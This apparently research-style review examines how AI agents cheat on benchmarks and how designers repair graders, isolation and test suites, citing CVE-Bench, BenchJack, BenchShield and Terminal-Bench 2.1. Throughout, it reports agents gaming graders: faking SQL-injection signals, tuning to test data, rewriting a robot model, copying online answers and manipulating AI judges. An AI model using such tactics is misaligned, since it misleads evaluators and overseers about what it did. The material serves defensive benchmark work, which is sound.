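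On a broader set of planted openings, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose flaws had not been planted. peralice had raised the task's target score to make it hard to pass honestly. Fable 5.2 tuned its solution to the test data and moved work outside the part of the program that the grader timed.

peralice spent only a couple of days on these tests and calls the findings very tentative. One ordinary task cannot establish how often the model cheats elsewhere. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a low score on planted openings as a low false-pass rate on ordinary benchmarks.

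### From planted openings to ordinary benchmarks

The same model can cheat at very different rates in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in 30.4% of Dreadnode's baseline runs and 4.3% under the severe prompt. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an earlier METR result in which frontier models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks.

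Model rankings from the planted games do not reliably carry over to other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cheating rate in those games but tried to cheat in 56.5% of its baseline runs on Cybench, the second-highest rate on that benchmark. Using the planted-game rankings to correct another benchmark's scores would therefore introduce a new error.

The choice of opening can favor some models. Anthropic raises this problem in its work on constructed safety scenarios, where results may differ between models partly because researchers did not find the version of a scenario that causes each model to misbehave. A model that ignores a solution file may still exploit a bug, as GPT-5.4 did.

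Effects that recur across experiments are more likely to hold on other benchmarks than the exact rates are. Instructions against cheating reduced it on Cybench, in contradictory coding tasks and in games, but some cheating remained on Cybench and in the games. Harder tasks increased cheating in the games and in Thaman's longer workflows. Evaluators can use these findings to decide which runs to inspect first, such as those on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. To estimate how much cheating raises scores on their own benchmark, they still have to test the same agents with the opening available and with it closed.

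## Repairs tested before and after, by class of flaw

Running the same agents before and after a flaw is fixed shows whether the repair works. Some researchers have done this for whole benchmarks, and others have attacked the repaired version. Replaying only the old exploit is a weak test, because the repair may have closed one route and left others open.

### CVE-Bench: signs of an attack and the attack itself

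Zhu and colleagues used their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents exploit known software vulnerabilities. They found two checks that an agent could pass without carrying out the attack.

One check in CVE-Bench tested for time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker adds a command to a web request so that the database pauses if a guess is right, for example if a password starts with "a". The delay shows the attacker whether the guess was right. CVE-Bench searched the database's log for the pause command and passed the agent if it found one. A command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Checking that the pause command had run removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points, a result that cybersecurity experts confirmed.

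In another attack, the agent had to make the vulnerable application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, and the agent could contact it directly because it was on the same network. Agents passed this check consistently in trial runs, which led the researchers to the bug. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked the shortcut.

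Both repairs make the grader look for something that only the intended attack produces. Designing such a check requires expert knowledge of each task, and repairing one fault does little to fix other faults. Neither repair would have stopped GPT-4o from flooding a server with random data, the shortcut that CAISI found in its own version of the benchmark.

For coding tasks, the equivalent remedy is a better test suite. In NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends tests that the agent can't see and that check different values from the visible ones, so that a program with copied answers fails. The extra tests that Yu and colleagues generated for SWE-bench Verified similarly exposed wrong solutions. But every added test can reject a correct solution that the test's author did not foresee.

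### Trivial answers, empty passes and AI judges

Wang and colleagues turned their eight flaw classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions address isolation, the handling of agent input, AI judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. The checklist covers security in more detail than the Agentic Benchmark Checklist does, but task design and reporting in less. Its questions are based on known flaws, and the group's patching experiments do not measure the effect of each question.

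Under the checklist, a grader for an answer as short as "4" should require an exact or nearly exact match instead of accepting any reply that contains it. Designers should also test the grader with wrong answers that it has to reject. Zhu and colleagues add that the reference answer should be too complex to guess. Strict matching can wrongly reject answers, as happened with "96.12" in CORE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer formats lowered scores by 5.3%. Stating the format in the task avoids much of this problem.

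The first step in repairing tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing is to run a null agent on them. Under the checklist, any score above zero for an empty response is a flaw. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes running the same check on every new or changed task in that benchmark.

The rule is simple to apply when every task requires some change. Where the agent should refuse, as in parts of τ-bench, designers also need evidence that it refused properly, such as a look-up of the ticket. The published corrections to τ-bench do not measure how well requiring this evidence works.

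An agent's answer can contain text that manipulates the AI judge grading it. The checklist recommends marking off the answer from the grading instructions, removing anything in it that resembles an instruction, and making the judge reply in a fixed format. Designers can also ask the judge about specific claims or actions instead of a whole transcript, and compare its verdicts with the results of simple rules.

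These measures make manipulation harder, but a language model still reads text that the agent wrote. When Wang and colleagues repaired WebArena, which uses an AI judge, they fixed several flaws at once, so the result does not show how much protecting the judge contributed. Replacing the judge with fixed rules eliminates the risk of manipulation but means rejecting some correct work, as happened with WebArena Verified.

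### Shared environments: patches against a new attack

When an agent and its grader share an environment, the fix is to move grading to one the agent has never used. The Agent-Eval Checklist recommends running the grading code outside the agent's container and copying the agent's results out before inspecting them. Tests and scoring scripts should be read-only, and the harness should check that they are unchanged. If the agent and grader must share a container, file permissions must prevent the agent from accessing anything the grader reads.

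A separate container does not help if the grader accepts whatever the submitted code reports. In the invoice example, a safer grader would run the repaired library in one container, send it test orders, and compare the returned totals with the correct ones in a second container. A bad repair could then not record its own wrong totals as correct. However, many test suites call functions inside the program directly and would need rewriting.

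Wang and colleagues tested how well ordinary patches work without such a redesign. After BenchJack built an exploit for a benchmark, a second coding agent read the exploit and the list of flaws and changed the benchmark's code. BenchJack then attacked the patched version. Both BenchJack and the patching agent ran on Claude Code.

The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack looked for new ones, the hack rate stayed below half its original level on only four of the ten benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. A patch to SWE-bench Verified can remove the configuration file that the first exploit added, but the submitted code still runs inside the program that reports the test results, so it can interfere with them in other ways. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixing such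 flaws means undoing design choices.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks on which the first patch had held up best. After three rounds of patching and renewed attack, the hack rate was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33.2%.

The researchers chose these four benchmarks because of how they responded to patching, so the result can't be extended to the other six. Wang and colleagues credit the four with strong isolation and structured output, but they also named an isolation failure as a main flaw in SWE-bench Pro. Their explanation therefore makes the distinction between bugs that can be patched and designs that need replacing seem clearer than it is.

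A hack rate of zero means only that this attacker found no more exploits in the patched version. A grader that rejects everything would also have a hack rate of zero, so designers should run the reference solutions again after every patch.

### BenchShield: tracing a score back to its source

Isolation can mean anything from hiding one file to grading on another machine. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimates what each of several measures would achieve alone. It also presents a system that is added to the evaluation harness and checks whether an agent reached its score by a permitted route. The paper shares two authors with BenchJack.

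BenchShield divides a run into stages, from setting up the task to releasing the logs, and applies six rules:

- The agent must not see protected material.
- It must not control anything that belongs to the grader.
- Only declared results may pass from the agent to the grader.
- The score must come from the grader.
- A crash or malformed output must count as a failure.
- Nothing protected or left over may leak into feedback or later runs.

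A seventh condition is that the accepted result matches the task's intended meaning. BenchShield cannot establish this by tracking files, so it gives language models the relevant evidence to assess.

Before a run, a static check of the task's files and settings traces how the agent, or information it should not have, could affect the score. During the run, the harness records what the agent changed, what it submitted and where the score came from. BenchShield then reports one of four results: the run was clean, a flaw existed but the agent did not use it, the agent used or tried a forbidden route, or the evidence is insufficient.

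#### Where the 69% comes from

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 456 human-labeled transcripts and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). That figure does not show how common reward hacking is across the more than 31,000 public runs, although they present it as confirming the scale of the problem there.

SkillsBench and ClawsBench supplied the 31,482 runs but only 73 of the 456 transcripts. The other 383 came from the checks that Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers run on proposed tasks. In one of these checks, according to Terminal-Bench, the maintainers tell an agent to cheat. Zheng and colleagues confirm that their collection includes requested exploits, and they do not describe it as a random sample.

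Of the 73 transcripts from SkillsBench and ClawsBench, 62 contain reward hacking. Reward hacking therefore occurred in at least 0.2% of the 31,482 runs, and the true rate could be higher because nobody labeled the rest. The transcripts are useful for studying how exploits work and for testing detectors, but they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat.

#### What each isolation measure would have prevented

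The researchers asked whether a given measure would have prevented each recorded exploit. They counted a task as protected only if the measure would have prevented every recorded exploit of that kind on the task.

| Measure used alone | Share of exposed tasks it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for grading | 82–95%, for each of the first four rules |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the tasks where agents saw protected material |
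| Running the agent without administrator rights | About half of the tasks where agents saw protected material or took control of the grader's files |
| Read-only task files | A third of the tasks where agents took control of the grader's files |
| Blocking the network | 2% |
| Restricting low-level system functions | 2% |

A separate grading environment clearly gives the most protection. But the percentages are estimates from old exploits, because nobody reran the agents with the measures in place. The true protection could be smaller, since an agent blocked from one exploit may look for another, and BenchJack often found one after a patch.

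None of the measures helps when a grader records an error as a pass. Wang and colleagues found this fault in MLE-bench, where a crash during scoring left the score missing and later steps did not treat that as a failure. The remedy is to count crashes, timeouts and malformed results as failures and keep them in the total.

Isolation also cannot repair a weak criterion. One Terminal-Bench 3 task asked for a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The agent submitted the file the task asked for, but its program rewrote the robot model so that the robot weighed almost nothing. Almost any movement then satisfied the physics checks. A grader that used its own protected copy of the robot model would have prevented this.

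#### Accuracy and cost

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield's verdicts on 144 runs of tasks where the static check was inconclusive. BenchShield returned a verdict in 126 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It labeled none of the 60 deliberate exploits clean, but it identified only 50 of them as violations. It also wrongly attributed a violation to the agent in three of 50 honest runs on flawed tasks.

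A language model that read only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time on a separate sample of 40 transcripts, which is worse than guessing, and missed 65% of the exploits. CAISI's reviewers did better once they knew the intended solution, which this model did not receive, so the result does not generalize well to transcript review. It still supports keeping records that the transcript lacks, such as which files the grader read.

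The file-based part of a BenchShield verdict takes under two minutes and needs no AI model. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, which would add $2,500 to $5,000 to one pass through 500 tasks. Designers also have to convert their tasks to BenchFlow, the evaluation framework BenchShield runs on.

### Reachable answers and the price of going offline

Answers on the agent's machine are usually easy to remove. CAISI advises deleting version histories, configuration files and other leftovers that reveal the solution. Answers on the public internet are harder to keep from the agent, because internet access also has legitimate uses.

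In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. On cybersecurity tasks, they also read documentation and summaries of programming languages, and looked up factors of large numbers in a public database. A working programmer or security researcher does the same. Blocking all of this could make an agent look less capable than it would be in use, which matters when a test is meant to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability.

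According to NIST, CAISI runs its coding evaluations fully offline but allows package installation and a list of approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations. This compromise is sensible because package access can expose solutions to coding tasks. A bug in an open-source library often has a published fix, and o3 once obtained newer code through a package service. Packages are unlikely to contain walkthroughs for hacking competitions.

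If a benchmark runs offline, its designers have to install every package an agent might reasonably need. A private copy of the package service would be more flexible, but its contents would have to predate the fix. Lists of approved sites also need upkeep, and CAISI plans to monitor which sites agents try to reach.

Estimates of how much a network block helps vary widely. In the BenchShield collection, it would have protected only 2% of exposed tasks. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* names online solutions as the most common loophole in submissions, and in Dreadnode's test on Cybench, agents searched the web in 96% of the baseline runs in which they cheated. The age of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. Cybench's challenges have had public walkthroughs for years, while most of the BenchShield transcripts come from checks on newly proposed tasks. A network block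 is therefore most valuable for old, public benchmarks.

Evaluators who are unsure whether to block internet access can run a sample of tasks with and without it. If access never makes an agent worse, the agent's score with only legitimate internet use lies between those two scores. The choice hardly matters if the gap is small, but if it is large, someone has to read the transcripts to see whether the agents were consulting documentation or copying answers.

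### Rules, transcripts and stated conditions

Some loopholes can't be closed without also preventing legitimate work. For these, CAISI recommends clear rules in the prompt. Its own Cybench prompt had not told agents that they couldn't look up walkthroughs. Its CVE-Bench prompt had been too strict, forbidding agents to look up any further information about the vulnerability, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new CVE-Bench rules permit that download but forbid the use of published analyses and exploits. They also state that causing the required effect without exploiting the specified vulnerability counts as a failure.

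Prompts reduce cheating but don't eliminate it, as Dreadnode's experiment showed, so CAISI also wants evaluators to enforce the rules. If violations are rare, people can find and discard the affected runs after the test. If they are common, an AI judge can check every run and mark those that broke a rule as failed. Discarding runs can distort the score, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so evaluators should report how many they discarded.

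Clear rules also helped the reviewers, and CAISI's transcript search raised fewer false alarms after the prompts changed. To develop the search, CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much and then narrowed their instructions, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. CAISI advises benchmark designers to publish intended solutions in a form these tools can read. This could leak the solutions to agents, so designers may prefer to share them only on request.

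Finally, CAISI recommends that benchmark developers state the test conditions, including whether agents have internet access. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading other evaluators' transcripts. Scores from the two settings are not comparable even if no agent cheats.

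### Terminal-Bench 2.1: repairing 28 of 89 tasks

A benchmark can also go wrong after its release, because changes to packages, websites and online services can make a working task impossible. Users filed more than 50 defect reports on Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release, even though people had reviewed and attacked its tasks beforehand.

Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks and repaired 28 of them for version 2.1. Some of the 28 had more than one fault:

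| Fault | Tasks affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 (57%) | State the hidden requirement, or accept any solution that fits the instructions |
| Something outside the task has changed | 12 (43%) | Remove the dependency, or fix it to one version |
| Too little time, memory or computing power | 8 (29%) | Give at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests need |

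Terminal-Bench (2026), the official announcement, counts nine tasks with outside changes instead of 12. In one task it describes, the instructions called for code in one dialect of the database language SQL, but the tests required another.

The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. Most scored higher on the repaired one. The largest gain was 12.1 points, equivalent to almost 11 more passes on 89 tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 with the Claude Code scaffold. The two weakest agents scored lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

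Five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repairs, which centered on the tests, and more than half the time afterward. Their rejected solutions had often been valid. Some other repairs made tasks stricter and removed false passes, so the rise in the average score reflects both gains and losses. According to Buchanan and colleagues, 28.8% of the text agents generated in failed runs on the changed tasks went into work confirmed as solvable in version 2.1.

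#### How stable the ranking was

The ranking changed little. Its Spearman correlation between the two versions was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. This measure compares each agent's rank before and after. If d is the change in an agent's rank and n the number of agents, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. The largest move was three places. The broad order of strong and weak agents stayed the same, but a customer choosing between adjacent agents on the leaderboard could have drawn the wrong conclusion from version 2.0 about which was better.

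Time limits also affected comparisons. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 timed out. With the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. The standard score therefore measures speed as well as ability, and changing the time limit also changes what the benchmark measures.

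#### Finding the next fault

Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to collect evidence, suggest which tasks were faulty and draft repairs, which people then reviewed. The agents flagged 35 tasks, and 20 of those (57.1%) were among the 28 on the final list of faulty tasks, so the agents found 71.4% of the list. This comparison overstates the agents' accuracy, because their suggestions had helped to create the list.

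A trial on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, is more independent because people reviewed every task. They confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the agents had flagged. They also found faults the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. AI auditors can reduce the work, but people still have to check the tasks that the auditors don't flag.

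Regularly running the reference solutions is a simpler and better way to catch tasks broken by outside changes than using AI auditors. The cheaper auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, but every such change in Terminal-Bench 2.0 broke the reference solution, so rerunning it detects the fault without a model's judgment. Pinning all software to fixed versions prevents much of this drift, though the frozen environment gradually becomes less like the software people use.

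#### Keeping scores comparable

Repeated repairs make old and new scores hard to compare, and rerunning every agent is expensive. Terminal-Bench now gives each task a version number that shows what must be redone after a change. If the change doesn't affect scores, the old results remain valid. If only the grader has changed, the harness can regrade the saved results. Agents have to repeat a task only when the agent's environment has changed.

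Existing runs can be regraded without being repeated only if the grader has its own container. Apart from any effect on cheating, isolation therefore reduces the number of new runs that later repairs require. Gabor had proposed a similar approach for a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, with new runs only on the updated tasks. The maintainers also keep adding harder tasks, and Snorkel AI (2026), a contributor to the benchmark, reports that version 4.0 has already followed 3.0.

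### Remedies compared

| Flaw | Remedy | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | Grade in a separate environment | Would have protected 82–95% of exposed tasks in the BenchShield collection; patches without a redesign often failed | Some test suites need rewriting |
| Reachable answers | Keep answers and version histories off the agent's machine | Hiding the grader's files would have stopped most recorded leaks | Public copies may remain online |
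| Unsolvable tasks that idle agents pass | Run a null agent; require evidence of a proper refusal | τ-bench's corrections do not isolate the effect | A required look-up can fail an agent that learned the fact another way |
| Trivial ground truth | Use answers that are hard to guess and state the format | Known exploits; no separate effect measured in the repairs above | Strict formats reject some correct answers |
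| Weak tests or matching | Check the real effect; add hidden tests | Removed a 32.5-point overestimate in CVE-Bench | Needs expert work on each task |
| Trusted agent output | Compute the verdict outside the agent's reach; count errors as failures | SWE-bench Pro's hack rate fell below 10% after three rounds of patches | Submitted code still has to run somewhere |
| Manipulable AI judge | Mark off the agent's text; compare verdicts with fixed rules | WebArena's hack rate fell to zero, but after several repairs at once | The judge still reads text from the agent |
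| Open internet access | Work offline or allow approved sites | From 2% of exposed tasks in the BenchShield collection to 96% of cheating runs in Dreadnode's baseline | Blocks some legitimate work |
| Drifting environment | Fix versions; rerun reference solutions | Contributed to gains of up to 12 points in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Needs constant upkeep and versioned scores |
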